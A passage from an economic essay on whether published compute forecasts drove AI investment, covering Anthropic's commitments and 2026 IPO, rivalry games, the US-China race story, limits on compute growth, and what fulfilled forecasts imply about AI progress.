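These deals resemble OpenAI's circular financing, but so far Anthropic's customers, rather than its investors, have in effect paid most of its bills, including most of its compute costs. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, compared with the $141.1 billion it had raised since it was founded.

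Even unspent, the money has probably helped Anthropic place orders. A supplier takes less risk in signing a ten-year contract with a customer that has $130 billion in the bank. Anthropic raised nearly $111 billion of new financing in the first half of 2026, including $65 billion in a May funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) said it would spend some of the May money on more compute.

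Suppliers may also know more about demand than other investors do. Amazon can see how much of its capacity Anthropic uses, so its decision to invest is some evidence of demand. But it is weaker evidence than the same decision by a well-informed investor with nothing to sell, because Amazon also gains from Anthropic's order and might accept a lower return on its Anthropic shares to get it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic and buy its models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in the filing that they might put their own computing needs first or use what they learned about its business against it. Their formal power over Anthropic is limited. It has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The larger danger for a supplier is losing a shareholding and a major customer at the same time if Anthropic fails.

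### The share sale

In late October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Within a day or two, some investors were instead discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, according to Parekh. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that on November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had given, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

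The shares closed their first day of trading just above $97. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they had gained 17 percent on a day when US share indexes were at seven-month lows.

These prices depend on revenue several years away. Before Anthropic published its filing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. It would also have to keep 40 to 50 percent of that revenue after the direct costs of providing its services. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by 50 to 60 percent a year until 2030. Investors in the November sale accepted a valuation more than 50 percent higher than May's, so they presumably expected more.

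### How far revenue supports the commitments

The orders Anthropic placed before 2026 look cautious in hindsight, since by the summer it was renting extra compute at high prices. Many of its largest commitments through October came after its revenue had taken off, so it was reacting to sales as well as forecasting them. It agreed to its $100 billion deal with Amazon just after a quarter in which it earned $4.7 billion, more than in all of 2025. Between May and October, as revenue kept rising, it signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute.

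Sales to date are much weaker support for the $895 billion total. The contracts last from one to 20 years. Assuming for simplicity that Anthropic paid the total evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, more than its entire revenue at the third-quarter rate. To keep its compute spending at 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, it would need revenue of about $187 billion a year, or 2.8 times the third-quarter rate.

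At the third quarter's growth rate of 47 percent, Anthropic would reach $187 billion a year in about eight months. At 10 percent a quarter, still fast for a company of that size, it would take more than two and a half years. The payments will also be uneven, and some of the largest come early, such as those for the SpaceX deals, which run only through 2029. Anthropic can therefore afford its commitments if growth slows gradually, but could find them very hard to pay if growth slows abruptly.

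Anthropic is better protected against weak demand than the firm in the invented example. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If all the proceeds of the share sale went to the company, it now has about $228 billion, roughly half of the $441 billion that Tully counted as non-cancellable. It could survive a year or two of weak demand, but probably not a decade.

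Whether Anthropic could sell its unused compute would depend on why customers left. If they switched to OpenAI, OpenAI would need more capacity and might buy some of Anthropic's. If businesses everywhere decided that AI was worth less than they had hoped, all the AI labs would have spare capacity at once, and Anthropic would have as much trouble finding a buyer as the owners of unused fiber-optic cable had in 2001.

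## How much of the investment the forecasts caused

In all six cases, somebody built or ordered at least part of the capacity a forecaster had predicted, but what happened next varied widely.

| Case | Who forecast | Who gained if people believed it | Who acted | Capacity | Demand | What set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Gordon Moore, then the industry's roadmaps | Fairchild and Intel | Chipmakers and their suppliers | Arrived roughly on schedule for decades | Came, often from products nobody had planned for | Leaking transistors and the cost of factories |
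| Internet traffic | UUNET | Network companies and investment banks | Fiber companies and their investors | Far more than customers needed | Came years late | Money, once traffic fell short |
| OpenAI | Its researchers and Sam Altman | OpenAI, its investors and its suppliers | Microsoft, SoftBank, Oracle, Nvidia | Growing fast, but much of what it ordered does not exist yet | Growing fast, but covered under half of costs in 2025 | Investors' confidence and construction times |
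| *Situational Awareness* | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Aschenbrenner and his fund | The fund's investors and imitators | Close to the essay's path so far, mostly because of large companies | Growing fast, but far below what the later years require | Debt for the fund, electricity for the industry |
| Washington and the grid | AI companies, developers and utilities | The same groups | Officials, regulators and utilities | Regulators have approved plants, with most still to come | Uncertain, since over half of one Ohio utility's requests vanished | Grid connections |
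| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic and the cloud companies that own its shares | Amazon, Google and other investors | Growing, with most of its contracts still to run | Outgrew its early orders | How fast revenue keeps growing |

In a loose sense, expectations caused all of this investment, because nobody builds a data center without expecting customers. It is more useful to ask how much less companies would have built if a particular forecaster had not published a forecast.

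### When the same news prompts both

Forecasts and investment can rise together because both respond to the same news. Suppose a laboratory trains larger and larger models and finds that each is better than the last. Its researchers publish a chart that extends the trend, and its directors, who have seen the same results, order more chips. An outsider sees the chart come out and the chips arrive, but the directors would have ordered just as many without the chart.

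Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't show how much investment the forecasts caused, because the same results can drive both. Suppose good results lead the researchers to forecast 12 gigawatts and the directors to build 12, while poor results lead the researchers to forecast 6 and the directors to build 6. Each extra gigawatt in the forecast would seem to add a gigawatt of data centers, even though the forecast had no effect. To measure the effect, an economist would need a case where the forecast changed but the results didn't.

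Errors come closest to providing a test of whether forecasts themselves cause investment. Internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days in 1998, so growth that fast can't have prompted both the claim that it was and the building of fiber networks, though easy money might have encouraged both. The correction to OpenAI's revenue in October 2026 is a clearer example, because AI shares fell even though customers had paid no less than before. But weak results from Alphabet, Google's parent company, were also hurting those shares.

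### Three tests

Most forecasts don't contain an error that helps show how much investment they caused. Researchers can still ask whether a forecast came before the spending, whether the people who spent the money said they relied on it, and whether they would have spent it anyway.

Timing rules out some causal explanations. OpenAI's scaling-law paper can't have caused Microsoft's first investment, which came six months earlier. *Situational Awareness* can't have started the AI boom, because companies were already spending heavily when it appeared. In July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner published it, a Barclays analyst asked Alphabet's executives whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year. The claim about Internet traffic, Anthropic's 2023 presentation and the forecasts behind new power plants did come before most of the money. Moore's 1965 article also came before the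 roadmaps, but the industry was already following the trend he described.

Explicit statements that a decision relied on a forecast are easiest to find in electricity planning, where utilities submit demand forecasts and regulators approve power plants because of them. Technology companies make such statements less consistently. On the same July 2024 call, the analyst asked whether AI models would soon stop improving for lack of new training data. According to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that "regardless of how that plays out", engineers were finding enough other improvements to keep progress going. If Alphabet's spending had depended on a compute curve, Pichai would probably not have treated the end of that curve as a side issue.

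Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reasons from forecasts. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him worrying about a company that plans for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three. He named no forecaster, and executives speaking in public tend to give reasons that investors will like, so such statements are fairly weak evidence of why companies invested.

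The third test is whether the investment had other causes, and for Alphabet the obvious one is revenue. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) reports that cloud revenue grew 82 percent in a year. *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win* (Lake, 2026) puts that revenue at $24.8 billion for the quarter, with an operating profit of $8.8 billion. Capital spending was $44.9 billion, about five times the cloud profit, and Alphabet's free cash flow fell to minus $5.9 billion. The company's operations therefore covered about $39 billion of the spending, or 87 percent, and Alphabet did not have to persuade lenders or new shareholders to provide that share.

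Smaller companies do have to raise money from outside. *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026) reports estimates that private lenders have more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies. Many of the borrowers are small operators that rent out computing power, or companies set up to hold a single project. Cheap credit can finance a boom with or without a famous forecast, as it did for fiber-optic networks, but lenders still need some estimate of future demand.

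Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted "massive capital destruction" in the United States as cheap Chinese models took customers from American ones. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, replied that it was illogical to say Alphabet had more demand than it could serve and yet could not earn a return. But a shortage only shows that customers want more than Alphabet can supply at today's prices. The return depends on prices over the whole life of the equipment, and Wood expects them to fall. Internet carriers were short of capacity in 1996 too. Some of Google's cloud demand also comes from Anthropic, in which Google has invested, so cloud revenue as a reason to invest isn't fully independent of the forecasts.

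### How rivalry can magnify a forecast

Rivalry might make companies invest even if nobody published a forecast. It might also greatly increase a forecast's effect on investment, depending on what a company gains by building when its competitor doesn't.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each have to decide whether to build a large data center. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

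| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 3, 8 |
| A builds | 8, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (10 rather than 8), because the new data center would cost more than the extra customers are worth. If B builds, A does better by building too (6 rather than 3), because it would lose many of its customers by holding back. The same is true for B. Two outcomes are therefore stable, both firms holding back and both building, because neither firm would do better by changing its choice alone.

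Each firm has to guess what the other will do. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will build, A expects a payoff of 8 − 2p billion dollars from building and 10 − 7p billion from holding back, so building is better when p is above 0.4. A well-known forecast of a building boom could raise each firm's estimate of p from 30 to 50 percent, and then both would build. Each firm would build even if it didn't believe that AI was about to become much more valuable, as long as it thought the other might believe it. Knowing that the other has read the same forecast makes this easier to think. The forecaster would look right, but a widely believed forecast of restraint would also have come true, and would have left each firm $4 billion better off.

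A small change to the numbers removes the forecaster's influence. If a firm that builds alone earns 12 instead of 8, because it captures its rival's best customers, each firm should build regardless of what the other does. Both then build and earn 6, with or without a forecast. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had built.

Chipmakers and their suppliers were in a better version of the first game, because both gained when they moved together. Which version AI companies are in depends on what a firm would gain by building alone, which outsiders can't observe.

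### The risk of underinvesting

Executives often describe a situation closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Pichai told the Barclays analyst that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" for Alphabet, and that it could find other uses for surplus equipment. Porat told an audience in October 2026, "By the time you need it, it's too late." Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk. He also thought a collapse like those that followed the railroad and dot-com booms was possible.

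If being late would cost a company much more than building too much, it can justify building with much less confidence in a forecast than the size of the spending suggests. Suppose building too much would waste $200 billion, and being late would cost an invented $1 trillion. The company should build if the probability that AI will be that valuable is above 200 / 1,200, or one in six. An executive who already puts the probability at one in three will build, so an essay that raises it to two in three won't change the decision.

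Published forecasts may therefore have mattered most years ago, when they helped make a remote possibility seem worth considering. That influence would be large and almost impossible to trace. The $1 trillion is itself a forecast of what AI will earn, so rivalry makes it riskier to ignore a forecast but doesn't remove the need for one.

### The story of a race with China

Governments have rivals too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict, even before any real race began. They also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, as companies competed for scarce researchers and China announced its aim to lead the world in AI.

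Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, is more critical. It disputes the claim that the United States and China are already racing to a level of AI that would give the winner lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes some of the assumptions behind the idea of such a race, including that AI can speed up AI research and that a leader could then keep its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will reach this level at some point, but he fears that the claim of a current race could make itself true. If American officials act as though China is racing, Chinese officials have more reason to start, much as firm B has more reason to build if it expects firm A to.

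Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, argues that China's main AI plan is about spreading AI through the economy and never mentions AGI. The Chinese government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a serious national AGI project would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise finds that only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence.

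People have used the story of an AI race to ask for money. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds".

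The reply is that Chinese companies are real competitors. Axios itself put the American lead at a couple of years at most. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, told Shontell that 70 percent of its usage came from outside China. A Lowy Institute commentary describes Chinese laboratories as determined competitors that are winning customers abroad, although its author doubts that any lead would become decisive.

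Both sides can be largely right, because competing for customers is different from racing for permanent control. Competition for customers is enough to explain why Alphabet or Microsoft would build. A government needs a stronger reason to lease federal land or restrict exports, and the story of a race for permanent control provides one. But as Transformer describes, Biden's officials used that story to justify keeping American chips from China, while some of Trump's used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Since officials used the same story to justify opposite policies, it probably helped them defend their choices more than it determined those choices.

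### What weakens the loop

Construction time limits how quickly even an influential forecast can come true. Epoch AI added up the delays from new bottlenecks and estimated that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the wait. A project costing $10 billion to $30 billion may need its own large power plant, which takes two to three years to build. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories. Epoch AI is unsure of the exact delay, and elsewhere in the same analysis it estimates eight months and allows that it could be four. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it completed a 100,000-chip cluster in 122 days.

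Waiting for the results of one project before funding the next slows growth, even if investors stay just as enthusiastic. Suppose they will pay for a tenfold increase in compute each time. If each project takes one year, compute can grow tenfold a year. If each takes two years, it can grow only 3.2-fold a year, and if each takes three, 2.2-fold. Epoch AI notes that investors could shorten the cycle if they found a way to judge a model's economic value before its release.

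Growth in computing power also depends on budgets, which can't rise forever. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of training costs, estimates that the largest training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. On the same trend it would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the analysis considers unlikely unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. With flat budgets, the computing power of the largest system would grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Bigger budgets therefore account for almost three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts can influence budgets more easily than hardware prices, but budget growth can also stop more suddenly.

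Component shortages limit how many AI chips can be made, and money can't quickly remove that limit. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory and specialized packaging to connect them to the processor. If packaging plants can finish only a million chips this year, companies that order two million because of a forecast will still get only a million. A reader replying to *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced production, and that its share was growing as fast as packaging and memory supplies allowed. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency still listed both among the main limits on data centers.

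Shareholders can also turn against a spending forecast, as they did when Alphabet reported its results in July 2026. Advisor Perspectives' *Alphabet Investors Sound a Warning for Profligate AI Spending* (2026) reports that the shares rose slightly after the results, then fell by as much as 4.6 percent when executives said they would spend more. Investors had already seen the cloud figures, so the new spending plan is the most likely cause of the fall. By the end of the next day, the shares were down more than 6 percent. Gerut (2026) had described a similar response in February, noting that investors reward spending they consider justified and punish the rest.

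Despite the fall in Alphabet's share price, Porat said in October that the company would spend significantly more in 2027. Unlike a company that depends on new shares or loans, Alphabet could ignore the fall for a while.

### Forecasts that work against themselves

A rush to build can raise chip prices, which can help fulfil a forecast made in dollars while making the compute forecast behind it harder to meet. Suppose a forecast persuades AI companies to spend 50 percent more on chips, but factories can make only 10 percent more. The average price rises by 36 percent (1.5 / 1.1 = 1.36). A forecast of 50 percent more spending would be exactly right, but a forecast of 50 percent more chips would be far too high. A company whose budget stayed the same could buy about a quarter fewer chips than before.

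Forecasts can also provoke local opposition to data centers and restrictions such as the US controls on chip exports to China. The research firm Rhodium Group warns that the controls and China's responses are each prompting more of the other, and that China may look for leverage over the United States in places such as the Taiwan Strait. A conflict there could cut off the supply of TSMC's chips and leave both countries with far less compute than forecast.

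### A judgment on each case

We can be fairly confident that Moore's law affected the timing of new chips after about 1980, because many companies planned around it and some of their leaders said so. The claim about Internet traffic probably caused a substantial part of the excess fiber, but we can be only moderately confident of this, because companies could borrow and raise money cheaply and Global Crossing overbuilt without making the claim.

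The dates make it nearly certain that OpenAI's published curves did little to bring in Microsoft's first billion dollars. Private confidence in scaling mattered much more. Since 2025, forecasts have probably been necessary for most of OpenAI's commitments, because its revenue was far too small to pay for them. Confidence in this conclusion is high, but confidence about the influence of any single essay or chart is much lower.

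Aschenbrenner's essay almost certainly had little effect on total AI spending. Most of the money came from large companies with their own income, their own information and strong rivals. The essay may have made it easier for a few small, heavily indebted companies to raise money, though the evidence for this is thin.

Compute forecasts probably changed the arguments for federal policy more than the policies themselves, though confidence in this is only low to moderate. The effect on electricity is much clearer, because regulators would very likely have approved fewer power plants if demand forecasts had been lower.

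Anthropic could hardly have raised billions of dollars in 2023 without a forecast, since it had very little revenue. Its backers' rivalry with Microsoft and OpenAI probably mattered too. By 2026 it had enough revenue to justify large orders, but not orders worth $895 billion. Forecasts probably account for much of the difference. Confidence in this is only moderate, because fear of falling behind would have led Anthropic to order more than its current sales could support anyway.

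## What a fulfilled compute forecast says about AI progress

If forecasts helped pay for data centers, the data centers are weaker evidence for the ideas behind the forecasts. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI compute would grow enormously, because larger models would be far more capable, can now cite the data centers being built as evidence, but some of the people paying for them had read predictions like that one.

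We can measure how much this matters with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that more compute brings large gains in general ability, and the observation is that compute grew as forecast. The probabilities below are invented.

Suppose first that nobody reacts to the forecast. If more compute brings large gains, companies will keep buying it, and compute will grow as forecast with a probability of 0.8. If it doesn't, most of them will stop, and the probability is 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Someone who sees compute grow as forecast should therefore multiply their odds that more compute brings large gains by 4, which moves them from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

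Now suppose the forecast attracts money. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the forecast comes true rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, because compute would probably have grown anyway. If the hypothesis is false, it rises from 0.2 to 0.6, because believers pay for the compute before anyone finds out that the gains are small. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a fulfilled forecast raises a 50 percent probability that the hypothesis is true only to 60 percent.

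Both increases follow from the assumption that the forecast prevents half of the shortfalls that would otherwise have happened. The table shows results for other shares.

| Share of shortfalls the forecast prevents | Chance of growth if the hypothesis is true | Chance of growth if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 80% |
| A quarter | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 68% |
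| Half | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Three-quarters | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 50% |

A failed forecast is equally informative whether or not people acted on it. Without feedback, the chance of a shortfall is 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false. If feedback prevents half of the shortfalls in each case, the chances are 0.1 and 0.4. A shortfall is four times as likely if the hypothesis is false, with or without feedback, so it lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 50 percent to 20 percent.

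The assumption of equal shares may understate how strongly a fulfilled forecast supports the hypothesis. If investors check the results of one project before paying for the next, a forecast will prevent a smaller share of shortfalls when the gains are small. Suppose it prevents half of them if the hypothesis is true but only a quarter if it is false. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 69 percent.

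Several years of fulfilled forecasts in a row are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each year independently provided a likelihood ratio of 1.5, three years would provide a combined ratio of 3.4 and raise a probability of 50 percent to 77 percent. But one wave of enthusiasm or one ten-year contract can pay for all three years, in which case the years are not independent and the probability should rise by less.

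### Which observations money can distort

Forecasts distort spending figures most, because a board or an investor can decide to spend based on a forecast alone. They distort chip counts nearly as much, because new AI chips mainly show that someone was willing to pay for them. The effect on chip counts is slightly smaller because factories can't expand immediately, so some of the extra money only raises prices.

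A model's ability at a given level of compute is much harder for a forecast to influence. If two laboratories train the same model on the same data with the same number of operations, the one that believes more strongly in scaling won't get a better result. A forecast can still affect that ability by attracting money, some of which pays for research. Better methods then make a model more capable for the same compute, and someone comparing this year's largest model with last year's may attribute that gain to the extra chips. Rising research effort played a similar role in Moore's law.

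Money also pays for training aimed at particular tests. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The growth sped up at about the time laboratories began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. But one of the four measures of ability that Epoch AI examined, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This may be because laboratories had not aimed their recent training at conditions like those of the test, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

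Companies also choose which results to publish, and a company raising money has a strong incentive to choose the tests on which its new model did best.

Revenue is harder to distort than spending but easier to distort than ability at a given level of compute. Customers pay with their own money, and few care whether a compute forecast comes true. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Todd argues that free models keep prices low, so prices probably understate what AI is worth to customers.

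Investors' belief can still raise revenue. Their money lets a laboratory sell below cost and win customers who would leave if it charged full cost. Some firms may also buy AI because their directors have read the same forecasts as the investors. Repeat purchases are therefore better evidence of AI progress than first purchases, and the ninefold growth in spending by Anthropic's existing customers is more persuasive than the number of new subscribers.

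### Results that money can't buy

A defender of compute forecasts could reply that money can't produce a technically impossible result. Investment did not stop current from leaking through tiny transistors, and it could not have made language models write working programs if the method had been a dead end. If a forecaster said that a much larger model could do a certain task, and the model does it, it hardly matters who paid for the model or why.

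This is correct about what is possible. If a result can't happen when a hypothesis is false, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is zero and feedback can't raise it, so a single genuine success proves the hypothesis.

But most disputed claims about compute are stronger than that. A success doesn't show that the chips produced it, because the same money also paid for research. It also doesn't show that the result was worth its cost, or that the next tenfold increase in compute will bring another success. The reply doesn't defend input forecasts either, because people can build a data center that nobody needs.

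A forecaster can also get the date right while being wrong about how much compute a task needs. Suppose a forecaster believes that a task needs 100 times today's compute and that compute will grow fivefold a year. They would predict that the task becomes possible in 2.9 years. In fact it needs 1,000 times today's compute, but the forecast causes so much excitement that compute grows 11-fold a year. The task still becomes possible after 2.9 years, even though the forecaster underestimated the compute it needs by a factor of ten.

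### How much a date depends on spending

Most forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability depend on a forecast of spending, even if it is unstated. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how one such forecast would change if compute grew more slowly. They measured ability by time horizon, a metric devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that the agent completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

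In this model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A, so Y = F(AC). Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. The rate of improvement in A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly that compute speeds up research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

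After a short adjustment, A's percentage growth rate is λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, both sources of progress grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of that total. The steady trends of 2019 to 2025 then imply that F is a power law, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute, at the same slope in every case. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and tests, and 95 percent when they corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened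 somewhat for the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, which imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI agents would complete half of all month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old compute trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months for the first 28 months and every 14 months after that, a milestone eight doublings away arrives after 84 months instead of 56, a delay of 28 months. A milestone twelve doublings away arrives after 140 months instead of 84, a delay of 56 months. The tasks models can complete with 80 percent reliability are shorter than those they can complete with 50 percent reliability, so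 month-long tasks are further away at 80 percent and the slowdown delays them more.

Whitfill and colleagues call this scenario primarily illustrative, and the seven years depend on assumptions that may fail. The main one is that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a sudden acceleration from AI doing the research itself. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The flattening for large models matters more, because if returns to compute are already falling, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability rises from two years to seven.

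The trend has also changed. In January, METR (2026) added more tasks and revised its estimates. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the revision, estimates that time horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times as well. The paper's lasting result is therefore its method, which anyone can use with a different spending path to see how far the dates move.

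Merton's test for a self-fulfilling belief was whether the fact persists once the belief is gone. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives a formula for a rough version of this test. Suppose investors lose interest and the resources spent on training stay flat. If efficiency doubles every two years, the formula implies that laboratories would still remove about 25 percent of the removable prediction error over ten years, compared with 14 percent without any efficiency gains. If compute grew fivefold a year for the whole decade, the same scaling law would give about 64 percent, so a loss of confidence would cut progress by more than half but not stop it.

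### Two laboratories in late 2026

Laboratories can see what improves their models more directly than outsiders can, but they disagree about how much of the improvement comes from compute. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal measure of ability had been rising at a steady rate and that a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the laboratory attributed the high score to more compute and organizational investment. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

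This fits the hypothesis that more compute brings large gains, but supports it only weakly, because organizational investment also costs money and may explain part of the score. A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, calling it a major factor in recent gains in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may both be true, because AI could be helping with many parts of the research without speeding up the research as a whole.

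METR spent 11 weeks studying the same question at Anthropic and published its results on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

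METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how well it reflects wider ability. AP (2026) summarized the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which covers more than METR measured.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. If so, someone who extrapolated training compute in 2024 and correctly predicted what models could do in late 2026 was partly lucky, because much of the speed-up came from a factor the extrapolation left out.

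Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80 percent in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI made researchers four times as productive and their compute stayed the same, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. If their compute also rose fourfold, progress would be four times as fast, and compute would account for 45 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. After allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half.

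Tadepalli's model is simple, but it shows how compute used for experiments can cause progress that compute used for training runs did not. It also makes METR's finding easier to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues, who count compute for experiments as well as for training. Compute for experiments also costs money, and investors supplied some of that money because they believed a forecast.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks after METR published the assessment, so even a finding about the speed of research could attract money for more compute.

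### When a better model isn't worth more

A forecaster might correctly predict both compute and the model's prediction error and still be wrong about what the model is worth, because a scaling law predicts only the error.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model to show why lower error is hard to translate into usefulness. Suppose an answer has T tokens, all of which must be right. If L is the removable part of the model's error per token, the chance of a correct answer is roughly e^(−LT). The table shows what happens when a laboratory halves L from 0.02 to 0.01.

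| Length of answer | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 82% | 90% |
| 100 tokens | 14% | 37% |
| 1,000 tokens | Almost zero | 0.005% |

Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving this error takes about 90 times as much compute. OpenAI's 2020 law implied about a million times as much, partly because it did not separate out the error that no model can remove. A customer with medium-length tasks would see a large improvement from the new model, one with short tasks would see a modest improvement, and one with long tasks would see no change.

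Customers also value the same improvement differently. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants the agent to be right more often. Its success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so cheap models eventually perform almost as well as expensive ones. The other engineer wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and can keep benefiting from larger models indefinitely. A laboratory's revenue from its largest model depends on how many customers resemble the second engineer.

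OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It was the company's largest model up to then, built mainly by scaling up the initial training. It gave more correct answers to factual questions than GPT-4o and fewer made-up ones. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times its price for GPT-4o at the time. In April it announced a cheaper model, GPT-4.1, which it said was as good or better at many things, and in July it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

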